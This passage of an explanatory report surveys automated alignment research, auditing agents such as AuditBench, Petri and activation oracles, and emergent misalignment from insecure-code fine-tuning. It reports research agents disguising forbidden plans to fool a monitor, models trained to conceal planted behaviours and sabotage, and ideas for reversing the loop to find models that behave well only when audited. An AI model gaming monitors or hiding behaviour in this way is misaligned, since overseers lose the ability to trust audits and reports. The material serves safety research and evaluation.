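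Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical write-up identifies it as one with a PGR of 78%, so the researchers may never have tried the 97% method on the production system. They suspect they set up the trial poorly. One failed trial is weak evidence about the agents, but nobody has yet shown the April methods improving a commercial model.

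### The August research loop

The next study took on ten kinds of bad behaviour that already have public benchmarks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used Claude Opus 4.8 and more safeguards against cheating. For each failure, the loop ran as follows:

1. Four agents surveyed earlier research and wrote up the known methods for the others.
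2. Five research agents received a briefing that defined the failure, named the benchmarks, gave the target model's current scores and set out the rules.
3. Each agent chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results, so that it couldn't invent a justification afterwards.
4. Monitors, also running on Opus 4.8, compared the paper with the code. They rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model.
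5. The agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
6. A separate program scored the result. It disqualified any model that had become clearly worse at general knowledge, maths or following instructions.
7. The score went onto a shared leaderboard, and the agent began again with its notes and everyone else's code.

This continued for up to 48 hours. The score is similar to PGR, except that the upper limit is a perfect benchmark result instead of the fully trained student's performance. A model that rises from 60% to 80% has closed half of the gap to 100%.

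Each failure had three to five such benchmarks, and the agents had to maximise the geometric mean of the results across them. An agent that closed 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 43%, whereas the ordinary average would be 63%. If any benchmark fails to improve, the score is zero. An agent therefore can't do well by fixing the easy parts of a problem and neglecting the rest.

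The figures for the gap closed by the best method in each main run are from Chen and colleagues. The last column gives the size, relative to the original target, of the larger model on which they repeated the training.

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits the measure of success instead of doing the task | 96% | 2× |
| Deception | States what it privately treats as false when pressured | 82% | 4.5× |
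| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% | 1.8× |
| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 2× |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information wrongly | 57% | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% | 4.7× |
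| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | 2× |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 2× |

The results varied a lot. Exploiting the scoring rule was apparently easy to correct in a model, while sycophancy, which researchers have studied for years, remained mostly unsolved.

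### The withheld tests and the larger models

Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents by storing it under a user account the agents couldn't read. The top method improved on the untrained model in all ten cases. The researchers also used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour and grades the replies. The trained models did better in almost every comparison.

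These checks make it unlikely that the agents had only taught the models to pass particular tests. Using several benchmarks seems to have mattered, because the improvement didn't carry over when agents optimised only one.

The methods also worked when the researchers applied them to larger models. Anthropic's pages give two correct figures for the increase in size: 4.5 times, from the deception test, and 4.7 times, from the power-seeking test, which had the largest increase of the ten. The larger model in the power-seeking test had only 14 billion parameters, but in a separate week-long experiment, agents reduced all ten failures together in models with 32 and 72 billion.

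### Whether the agents beat 28 researchers

Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the deception gap, while experienced human researchers closed 20%. The 28 researchers had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had up to eight hours to devise a method. Together they proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures.

The comparison sounds more lopsided than it was, because the 20% is the average of the ideas that six researchers proposed for deception, while the 85% is the average of only the agents' best method from each of several runs. In a chart in the study, the leading human ideas for deception scored 51% and 68%, against 82% in the agents' main run. That fits Anthropic's other statement that Claude's best method was 20% better than the best human proposal.

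Even the smaller lead is due in large part to practice. The agents made roughly 150 attempts at each failure and saw a score after every one, while the researchers submitted a written idea and could not revise it. Under the scoring rule, an otherwise good idea that missed one benchmark received zero, as did any idea that failed the capability check. Only four of the seven failures had a human idea that passed the check and scored above zero. A researcher who had seen a zero would presumably have revised the idea and tried again.

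The best human idea for deception and the best agent idea were also much the same. Both train the model to answer under pressure as it does without pressure. The agents' advantage was in refining the idea. Chen and colleagues accept that this wasn't a direct comparison, and they suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then develop those methods further. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

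Chen and colleagues also found that 30 runs started from human ideas did no better than 30 started without them. But every run began with a survey of human research, which weakens this result as evidence against human guidance. In one trial on sycophancy, removing the survey lowered the agents' score by almost nine points. The survey may also explain why different starting directions helped so much in April but not in August.

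### What the fixes cost

The study's web version has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but its appendix contains the least flattering result. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The capability check passed these models because its samples were too small to detect a fall of less than about 11 to 13 points. A developer would hesitate to release a model that lies less but follows instructions noticeably worse.

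Chen and colleagues list other limits. They didn't test whether the improvements would survive further reinforcement learning, and the methods may have damaged skills that nobody measured. Benchmarks and simulated conversations are only stand-ins for real use. Specialists at leading AI companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have produced better ideas than the 28 researchers.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance. In eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would approve it. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result. However, the monitor ran on the same model as the agents and relied partly on their written reasoning. Anthropic warns that future models may not reveal their intentions as readily in that reasoning.

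### Aligning a stronger Claude

Anthropic hopes its models will eventually help align their own successors. To try this on a small scale, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet gone through most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could only create training data. In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap on Petri, using about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, closed 72%.

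That result is impressive for so little data, and it suggests that April's failure on a production model wasn't conclusive. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of Petri audit that measured its success. Anthropic's normal training must also address many problems besides these ten, so the 65% doesn't mean that 2,400 examples could replace it.

### Research without a score

Much research has no number to maximise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle such research. They gave an agent the central question from each of two not-yet-published papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked members of the original research teams to review what it wrote. One question was how language models' personas are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data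 is given data unlike its training data.

The agents ran on Opus 4.8, the model used in the August study. They had six days, $3,000 for model usage and additional money for compute. The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents handled the engineering without trouble. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their early hypotheses resembled the original teams' first ideas. But they tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, gave up on the ambitious ones within hours, and wrote long, cautious papers about what hadn't worked. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 budget unspent.

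A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in similar ways. The study is still very small, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. But the agents' own AI reviewers also never recommended accepting the final papers.

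Together with the August study, this is good evidence that the score matters as much as the agent. The same model searched productively when it could see after each attempt whether it was getting closer, but struggled when it had to decide for itself what counted as progress.

### Mistakes that nobody catches

Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute worry about this unscored work in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They argue that a developer could use honest agents that aren't trying to sabotage anything and still become convinced that a dangerous model is safe.

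Nobody can measure directly whether an advanced model would do something terrible in the real world, because the test itself could be catastrophic. Researchers instead measure substitutes, such as honesty scores, and judge what they imply. People often make these judgments badly, and agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people don't notice.

Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it only 0.1% of the time. But if all three fail for the same reason, perhaps because the model recognises that it is being tested, the chance is still 10%. Agents built from the same model are likely to share blind spots, so a thousand of their experiments may provide much less evidence than a thousand independent ones.

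Chen and colleagues reply that their own task is comparatively safe to automate, because benchmarks chosen in advance determine whether a fix works. That's a fair answer for the ten failures, but someone still has to decide whether those benchmarks measure what matters. The fall in instruction-following shows how easily a model can pass a check that is too loose.

### Turning the loop on other targets

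None of the three Anthropic studies discusses misuse of such a loop in its main text, so the analysis below is partly inference. There is, however, direct evidence that the loop can improve capability.

Kirgis and colleagues list several experiments in which agents improved capability in much the same way. In PostTrainBench, an agent has a fixed time to train a small language model to answer questions better. This closely resembles the August study but uses different benchmarks. In another experiment, agents searched for faster ways to train a small model, and they beat the human record used for comparison. The list also includes the April alignment study.

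It belongs there because PGR measures accuracy. A method that gets better performance from poor labels could help a developer train a model to be honest when people can't check its answers, and equally to write better code when people can't check the code. The agents' tools in August were general too: fine-tuning, choosing examples, and training a model to prefer one answer over another.

The agents could also be used to optimise for bad behaviour, though this is an inference. Whoever runs the August loop could reverse the jailbreak score, so that the agents strengthen whatever makes the model comply with harmful requests. Some of the agents' jailbreak fixes already edited the internal pattern behind refusals, which an attacker would want to switch off. In A3, the first agent writes requests that make a model misbehave. It runs ten rounds of five or six guesses and writes 20 harmful requests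 for each guess, which comes to at least 1,000 requests for a single failure.

Claude might refuse to take part, and a monitor might reject the plan. But Anthropic has published the code for all three systems, so someone else could replace the monitor and run the loop with a more compliant model. This isn't a strong argument against publishing, because simple retraining already removes an open-weight model's refusals, and an automated researcher would add little to that.

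It could help more with subtler tampering. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a large model better at recognising tests. A tamperer could keep those methods and search for a model that behaves well in an audit and badly elsewhere. None of these studies tested how well this would work.

### Whether research skill can favour safety

A developer can restrict a model's ability to do advanced AI research. Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately did this with Claude Fable 5, so they couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model. A limit like this slows capability research by outsiders, but it also slows outsiders who study safety or try to measure how close AI is to automating research. It doesn't restrict how the developer uses an unrestricted version.

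A developer can also assign more agents to safety. The agents cost $4 an hour, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. A bigger problem is that capability research is generally easier to score, as Anthropic and Bowkis and colleagues both say. For this reason, Chen and colleagues expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability.

A small calculation with invented figures shows how large the difference could be. Suppose that agents do the scorable share p of a field's work k times faster, while the rest takes as long as before. The whole field then speeds up by a factor of

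1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If 80% of capability research is scorable and agents do that part ten times faster, capability research as a whole moves about 3.6 times as fast. If only 30% of safety research is scorable, the same agents make safety research 1.4 times as fast. Agents that do the scorable part a hundred times faster would raise the capability speedup to 4.8 but leave the safety speedup at 1.4. If researchers find ways to score 60% of safety work, a tenfold speedup on that part would make safety research 2.2 times as fast.

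The real shares are unknown. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier AI work is open-ended. Their agents failed at both questions, only one of which concerned controlling a model's behaviour. If capability research also depends heavily on judgement, its lead will be smaller than in this example.

Still, the calculation supports funding ways to measure bad behaviour before funding better agents. Chen and colleagues propose, for instance, software that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. They also want agents to look for better ways to catch sabotage and to make an AI system's reasoning easier to monitor. This work has fewer obvious uses in making a model more capable, although a test for a failure can also guide someone who wants to cause it.

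A more ambitious remedy would be an AI judge that could reliably grade open-ended research. Anthropic hopes that progress on weak-to-strong training will help produce agents that can evaluate such work. A reliable judge would remove much of safety research's disadvantage, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that it could drive rapid progress in AI research through reinforcement learning, and a developer could use it to train capability researchers as well.

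## AI agents that inspect other models

An auditing agent receives a model and has to work out what, if anything, is wrong with it, whereas the automated researchers in the August study had ten known failures to fix. An interpretability agent does similar work on a smaller scale, for example by finding out what one component of a model responds to.

Suppose a model gives honest feedback to everyone except employees of the company that made it, whom it always praises. An agent might discover this as follows:

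1. It chats with the model about many subjects and notices an oddly warm reply to a user who mentioned working for the company.
2. It guesses that the employer caused the warmth.
3. It sends the same weak business plan twice, changing only where the user works.
4. If only the employee gets praise, it tries a few more plans and then reports the pattern, with the conversations as evidence.

The third step matters most, because the first warm reply could have had many causes. The agent may also look at the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers call a tool "black-box" if it uses only a model's inputs and outputs, and "white-box" if it reads or changes the activations.

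To test an auditing agent, researchers train a model to have a particular bad behaviour, and usually to deny having it, then check whether the agent reports the behaviour. Commercial models are a poor test because nobody has a full list of their flaws.

### MAIA and the parts of vision models

MAIA, an early agent of this kind, inspected models that recognise images. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues at MIT describe it in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024). They built it from GPT-4V, a general model that could read text and pictures, and gave it a library of tools without training it for the job. They then asked it, for example, what a certain neuron (one small unit of a vision model) responds to.

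MAIA often began by fetching the 15 photographs that activated the neuron most. It then generated or edited pictures to test a guess. If a neuron seemed to respond to bow ties, MAIA could compare the neuron's responses to a bow tie on a pet and one on a child. To keep its expectations from biasing how it interpreted the pictures, it could also have a fresh copy of GPT-4V describe them without the record of the earlier experiments.

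Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA's descriptions of 100 neurons in each of three vision models. Another AI model turned each description into prompts for pictures that should activate the neuron and pictures that shouldn't, and the researchers measured how the neuron responded. MAIA's descriptions predicted the neurons' behaviour better than those of MILAN, a model trained specifically to label neurons from a fixed set of images. Human experts used the same tools as MAIA to describe a quarter of the neurons, and MAIA's descriptions were often as good as theirs.

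So a general model with tools beat a specialised model without them. But GPT-4V was also far more capable than MILAN, and the result doesn't show how much the experiments contributed. MAIA still needed people to steer it away from confirmation bias and from drawing conclusions from a few examples. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) reports that a successor, SAIA, could write experimental code more freely and use newer models.

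Letting an agent run experiments doesn't always improve its explanations. *Automating interpretability with agents* describes an attempt by outside researchers to improve on Delphi, the standard tool for labelling patterns of activity in language models. Delphi prompts a model to describe what a set of examples has in common. The researchers checked 50 of Delphi's explanations by hand and found that 38% failed in some way. They then built an agent that could test and revise its guesses. The agent matched Delphi's scores but didn't beat them.

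### Anthropic's three auditors

In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced three agents that examine whole language models.

The first agent, an investigator, can chat with the target model, search its training data and use white-box tools. In one published example, it used a white-box tool to guess that the target recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the target. Anthropic tested the agent on a model trained to keep a goal secret. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of four human teams had found that goal in an earlier contest.

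A single run of the investigator found the goal 13% of the time, and it often failed because it stuck to its first idea. Anthropic's more widely quoted figure of 42% comes from running many investigators and having another agent combine their findings. Ten independent runs with a 13% chance each would include at least one success about 75% of the time, but an auditor who doesn't know the answer would still have to recognise the right report among the wrong ones.

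The second agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher names. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. The third, a red-teaming agent, holds hundreds of conversations at once to provoke bad behaviour that nobody has specified. It brought out 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person then has to read the many suspicious transcripts it produces.

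Anthropic found that white-box tools and searching the training data were key to finding the hidden goal. This is the best result for specialised tools among these studies of language models, but it comes from one target model, which Anthropic had also used while developing the investigator. Outside auditors would rarely have access to the training data.

Anthropic later tested a version of its real pre-release audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a person and an auditing agent five models, three of which the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic. The pair identified all three and flagged neither of the harmless ones. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage, so the result is weak evidence that an audit would catch a model that does.

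### Fifty-six models with something to hide

AuditBench is a much larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, to show 14 behaviours. Some are obvious, such as constant flattery, while others are harder to notice, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or praising only Anthropic researchers.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained one set of models on chats in which an assistant showed the behaviour, and the other on 40,000 invented documents describing it. They report that, when asked, the document-trained models admitted the behaviour on about 51% of test prompts and the chat-trained ones on about 9%. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. The stronger method cut confessions to about 2% for the document-trained models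 and 1% for the chat-trained ones. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two ways of planting them and the two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a general model that could write up to 25,000 tokens per audit. It then submitted up to ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool set, for a total of 896 audits per tool set.

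| What the auditor could use | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of three other ways of prompting | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same, with a helper model: text completion | 58.0% |
| The same, with a helper model: writing the user's messages | 53.2% |
| The same, with a helper model: choosing how a reply begins | 51.6% |
| Chat and summaries from Petri, an automated audit | 30.9% |
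| Chat and a white-box tool meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools all work by getting more text from the target. In text completion, for instance, the target continues a passage as a document instead of replying as an assistant. This didn't help the auditor when it had to write the prompts itself, and in two thirds of those runs it never used the tool. The auditor did much better when a helper model wrote a varied batch of prompts and returned all the answers. Systematic questioning therefore worked better than plain questioning, while white-box tools did worse than the best black-box tools and, on many targets, worse than ordinary chat.

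White-box tools helped on the easiest models, those that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, raising the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four points. The hardest group had learned from chats and had the stronger training. Across all the tools, the auditor found only 22.2% of the behaviours in that group, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

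Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group most resembles a future model with a real problem. A model that picked up bad behavior in training would probably have learned it from examples and rewards, and might also have learned to conceal it. If so, the group that is hardest to audit resembles it most, and auditors still need to improve a lot.

### Why good evidence didn't help the auditor

An auditor can miss the answer even when its tool reveals it, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. In one example, the auditor was inspecting a model that cheats on impossible coding problems. A white-box tool picked out patterns related to competitive programming, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

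Tools can also distract auditors. Those who read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those with ordinary chat. Half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to most of the planted behaviours.

Several models expressed doubts about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to particular laws. With ordinary chat, the auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 runs on one such model. With a white-box tool that breaks activations into recognisable patterns, it succeeded in 8 runs, because the patterns led it to ask about AI policy. With a tool that describes activations in words, it succeeded in 14, though two of the black-box tools with a helper did slightly better, with 15. This model was also a favourable case, because it was one of 12 that the researchers had used to develop their tools.

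The scoring is generous as well. A report with one correct guess and nine false accusations counts as a success. Because all 56 models have a planted behaviour, the headline rates don't show how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model. The auditor was one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger one might make better use of the same tools.

### Models trained to read another model's activations

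The tool that described activations in words is an activation oracle. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made one in *Activation Oracles* by fine-tuning a copy of the model they wanted to inspect. The oracle receives a question in ordinary language, together with activations from the original model, and answers the question.

Training used about a million examples of three kinds. In one, the oracle answered questions about the instructions the original model was following, such as what tone to adopt. In another, it answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review was positive. In the third, it received the activations from a few words of text and predicted the words before or after them. This task needs no human labels, so researchers can make as many examples as they like.

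To insert the activations, the researchers put placeholder characters in the oracle's prompt and changed the oracle's own activity at each one:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

Here h is the activation already at that position, v is the activation taken from the original model, and the double bars mean the length of a vector. Dividing v by its length keeps only its direction. Multiplying by the length of h then makes the added vector as long as h, so the oracle can handle activations of very different sizes.

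Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the oracle could report something that appears nowhere in the text. They used models from earlier research that hint at a secret word but never say it. The oracle's training had not involved any models with secrets, but it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On models that secretly follow coded instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52%.

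Plain prompting remained competitive, though. On one of the three tests with secrets, the oracle did worse than the best black-box method, which had the target write the user's next message, starting from words such as "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat every other method on three of the four tasks overall. This is fair evidence that specialised training can produce a useful white-box tool, but weaker evidence that an auditor needs one.

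An oracle may use the activations to reconstruct the surrounding text and then answer from that, which reveals nothing more than reading the text would. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies this as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate, and proposes using better training conversations and activations from several layers of the model at once. The secret-word test avoids the problem because the word isn't in the text.

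The other difficulty is that an oracle can leave things out. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between information that is present in the activations and information that the oracle can put into words. A fine-tuned oracle can have a blind spot for a particular concept. If an auditor asks about deception and the oracle reports none, the auditor can't conclude that the model's activations contain no trace of it.

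### Whether reading activations adds to reading the transcript

The secret-keeping models are artificial, so in August 2026 some of the same researchers studied ordinary behaviour. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an agent called CHIVE that looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's answers and finds out what causes it. It runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour, each time changing something in the prompt, collecting new answers and counting how often the behaviour still occurs.

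In one case, a model wrote a faulty function for random numbers. CHIVE attributed the mistake to the names of the function's inputs, which it said had misled the model. If so, different names would prevent the mistake, and anyone can check this by renaming the inputs.

The researchers then used thousands of such experiments to test white-box tools. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and predicted whether a proposed change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. Some agents could also consult an activation oracle or one of two other tools that interpret activations, but none of them predicted better than an agent that had only read the conversation. The result held for two target models and three families of predicting models.

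The tools did sometimes help. For the faulty function, one tool's output indicated that the model was probably generating a number between a minimum and a maximum, which helped the agent see that the names were to blame. But other outputs misled the agent and cancelled out the gains. The tools usually described the behaviour and the feature of the prompt behind it, both of which the agent could already see in the conversation. They almost never identified the feature as the cause of the behaviour.

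Anthropic uses such tools in its system cards. It may report, for example, that a model regarded getting around its permissions as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently had it not seen this as legitimate, which is a causal claim. They recommend treating such claims as suggestive and verifying them by experiment where possible.

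The tools' defenders can point to two limits of the exam. Most of the behaviours were simple mistakes, and more deliberate misconduct may leave clearer traces. Also, anyone who can run the model can answer the exam's questions by making the change, whereas auditors need white-box tools mostly when they can't run a clean experiment. I still think the defenders now have to show that the tools work, because it would be strange if the tools helped only in cases nobody can check.

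Specialised training worked better when the researchers trained models to predict their own behaviour. They trained two Qwen models on CHIVE's results, and both became substantially better at predicting whether removing a hint from a prompt would change their answers, even though the training included no hints of that kind. In April, Anthropic announced a related technique, introspection adapters, which trains a model to report behaviours it learned during fine-tuning.

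### Petri, and what a good score leaves open

Many harmful behaviours appear only after several exchanges. Petri, the tool that Chen and colleagues used to check their trained models, tests for such behaviours in long conversations. Anthropic released it as open-source software in October 2025. Each conversation starts from a seed instruction, a researcher's short description of a situation to explore. Petri then scores the transcript for how concerning and how bizarre the tested model's behaviour was.

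Anthropic's *Petri* reports a trial on 14 leading models with 111 seed instructions. The trial elicited deception, attempts to undermine oversight, and cooperation with people who wanted to cause harm. Anthropic has also used its auditing agents for the system cards for Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in an exercise with OpenAI.

A bad result from Petri is useful because a person can read the conversation and judge it. A good result is much harder to interpret, partly because Petri explores only what its seeds suggest. In AuditBench, auditors given summaries from the standard seeds identified models that gave in to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for auditors using ordinary chat. But they recognised models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 using ordinary chat. Most of the standard seeds offer the target a chance to commit sabotage,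 so an auditor would learn little from them about its concern for animals.

An audit can miss rare behaviour even when its seeds are well chosen. If a model did something terrible in one conversation out of 1,000, an audit of 111 conversations would miss it about 89% of the time. With millions of users, the same model would do it thousands of times.

The target model may also recognise that it is being tested. Petri 2.0, which Anthropic released in January 2026, added 70 scenarios and measures to make tests harder to recognise. In March, Anthropic introduced a "realism win rate", which measures how easily a judge can distinguish Petri's conversations from real use. A high rate makes a good score more believable, but the target might notice clues that the judge missed.

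A good score is also weaker evidence when the developer trained the model to achieve it, as in the Sonnet 5 experiment. A developer deciding whether to release a model would do better to keep some scenarios out of training.

### Whether to publish interpretability research

Knowing how a model represents a safeguard internally can help someone weaken or strengthen that safeguard. But AI safety researchers have argued much more about the risk that understanding models will help developers make them more powerful before anyone can make them safe.

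Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain the computations inside a model. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) discuss the arguments for and against publishing this research. Publishing attracts researchers and lets them build on one another's work. But people who understand a system can usually improve it, and Hobbhahn and Chan expected the findings most useful for safety to also be the most useful for making models more capable.

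They acknowledged that interpretability had contributed to very few advances so far, since developers had relied mostly on broad ideas and trial and error. They didn't find this very reassuring, because interpretability might just not have been good enough yet to help anyone. They proposed that researchers publish low-risk work widely and show high-risk work to a small group of trusted people first.

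The essay also collected other researchers' opinions. Nate Soares wanted a large community whose members share findings with each other but not with outsiders, and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. Neel Nanda was more worried about which research people choose to do. He thought that work too harmful to publish was mostly not worth doing, and that beginners worried about the problem far too much. Stephen Casper noted that many methods for making a model easier to understand also make it perform worse, so they would be safer to publish.

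The strongest reply in favour of publishing was that far more people work on capability than on interpretability, so even research that helps both should help the smaller field more. Another reply quoted a blogger, 1a3orn, who compared interpretability tools to cars and software libraries, which improve because thousands of people use them and complain. He would accept capability arriving six months earlier if everyone could then look inside their models. Critics answered that capability researchers have more money and stronger incentives, and find improvements easier to make, so they may use a shared insight first.

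H3, a language-model design whose success some people attributed to interpretability, prompted the essay. In a later discussion, *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, Chan recalled that alarm about H3 had led to his conversations with Hobbhahn. He wrote that other researchers had also credited interpretability with advances, but he knew of none that had lasted as models grew. He didn't conclude that everything was safe to publish. Lasting advances of any kind are so rare that past cases give little warning of the next one, and a single one could have a very large effect.

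*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, from Stanford University, credits sustained study of attention, the mechanism by which language models relate words to one another, with many fundamental improvements. It counts these in interpretability's favour and calls for more research with a clear path from analysis to better models. It differs from Chan's view partly because it counts the informal analysis that developers do as they build models as interpretability. By that definition, interpretability has already sped up capability progress. Chan's view is easier to defend if only the structured study of finished models counts.

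The August 2026 results give some support to publishing for now. Tools that reveal nothing more than reading a transcript does are unlikely to give developers a major advance, and publishing that failure may keep auditors from trusting the tools too much. Hobbhahn and Chan's proposal would become more relevant if a tool could reliably explain causes, because developers could use the same explanations to fix a model's weaknesses.

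Anthropic has published its auditing agent, Petri, and Sheshadri and colleagues have released their 56 models and their auditor. These releases let outsiders check a developer's claims and let researchers compare methods on the same targets. But someone who wanted to plant a behaviour in a model could also use the public auditors to test and revise it until they no longer detected the behaviour. People who run audits can make this harder by keeping some of their scenarios private when they publish the software.

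## How training on attack skills can change a model's conduct

Sheshadri and colleagues gave their 56 models bad behaviour on purpose, but training can also change a model's conduct in ways that nobody intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with security flaws, and the models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad bad behaviour that appears after a model trains on a narrow kind of bad example.

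The finding raises a concern for developers who train models to attack. If training on flawed programs can turn a model against its users, training on a large collection of exploits might do the same or worse. In 2026, several models attacked real organisations during security tests, but there is little evidence that these attacks were cases of emergent misalignment.

### Flawed code and unrelated questions

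According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the answers in the original experiment's training data contained insecure code that users hadn't asked for. For example, a user might ask for the weather-station program described earlier, and the assistant would supply the flawed version without mentioning the missing check.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) repeated the experiment with data from Betley and colleagues. Its test questions cover subjects such as gender roles, what the model would do as ruler of the world, and what it would wish for. After training on the flawed code, the model gave misaligned answers 35.8% of the time.

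Betley and colleagues also trained two sets of control models, and neither became broadly misaligned. One set trained on secure code. The other trained on the insecure code, but with the requests rewritten so that the user wanted flawed code for a harmless educational purpose. In the 2026 rerun, models trained on this educational version gave misaligned answers only 0.6% of the time.

The second control is more informative. Both versions contained the flawed code, so the code alone can't explain the change. They differ in what the answer implies about its author. A programmer who slips a flaw into a trusting customer's software is betraying the customer, while a teacher who shows students the same flaw is helping them. The model seems to learn something about the kind of assistant it is, as well as how to write the code.

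However, the teaching version still changed the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained on it wrote insecure code about as often as the others. They also gave some misaligned answers when the researchers put "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" at the start of the conversation. That sentence contains no harmful request, and the original model behaved normally when given it.

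The 2026 rerun found a similar effect. When the prompt resembled the teaching requests from training, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6% to 7.3% overall, and to about 25% on the question about ruling the world. A developer who asked only ordinary questions would have concluded that the model was almost perfectly safe.

### How well the finding replicates

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the effect on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Misalignment rose on all six benchmarks. The increase was 23.1 percentage points on deception and 13.4 points on the paper's own alignment test. The paper suggests that deception rose most because the model may treat supplying flawed code without disclosing the flaws as a form of deceit.

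Other models are much less susceptible. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication by Schreiber and Goldstein, who found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, mostly among the largest. It also cites a study by Dickson, who found rates well under 1%. Dickson's teaching version produced less misalignment than the plain insecure code but significantly more than the original model. In the 2026 paper's own experiments, the teaching version did not reliably produce less misalignment than the plain one.

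Fine-tuning on any code may shift behaviour a little. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared bad training sets with harmless ones from the same field and in the same format. The harmless sets had almost no effect, except that Ministral-3-14B shifted noticeably after training on secure code. The secure-code set used different requests from the insecure-code set, so the paper treats the result as a possible confound.

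The replications leave little doubt that the effect is real in some models, but a developer can't predict its size from results on someone else's model. Good behaviour before fine-tuning doesn't protect a model either. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the models with the best initial alignment scores deteriorated most, though this may only mean that they are more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

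Training adjusts a model until its answers resemble the examples. A model could match the flawed-code examples by learning a narrow rule, such as "put flaws in programs", or a broad one, such as "harm the user". The examples don't indicate which rule the trainer intended.

*Follow the Gradient* cites research suggesting that the broad rule is easier to learn. Models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad examples ended up with much the same internal pattern, which represented misalignment in general. The broad solution also fitted the training data better than the narrow one and was more stable. The text used to train a model before fine-tuning includes many villains, so the model may already have a general pattern for bad characters that fine-tuning can draw on. This is roughly what the title about a "pre-existing persona subspace" means.

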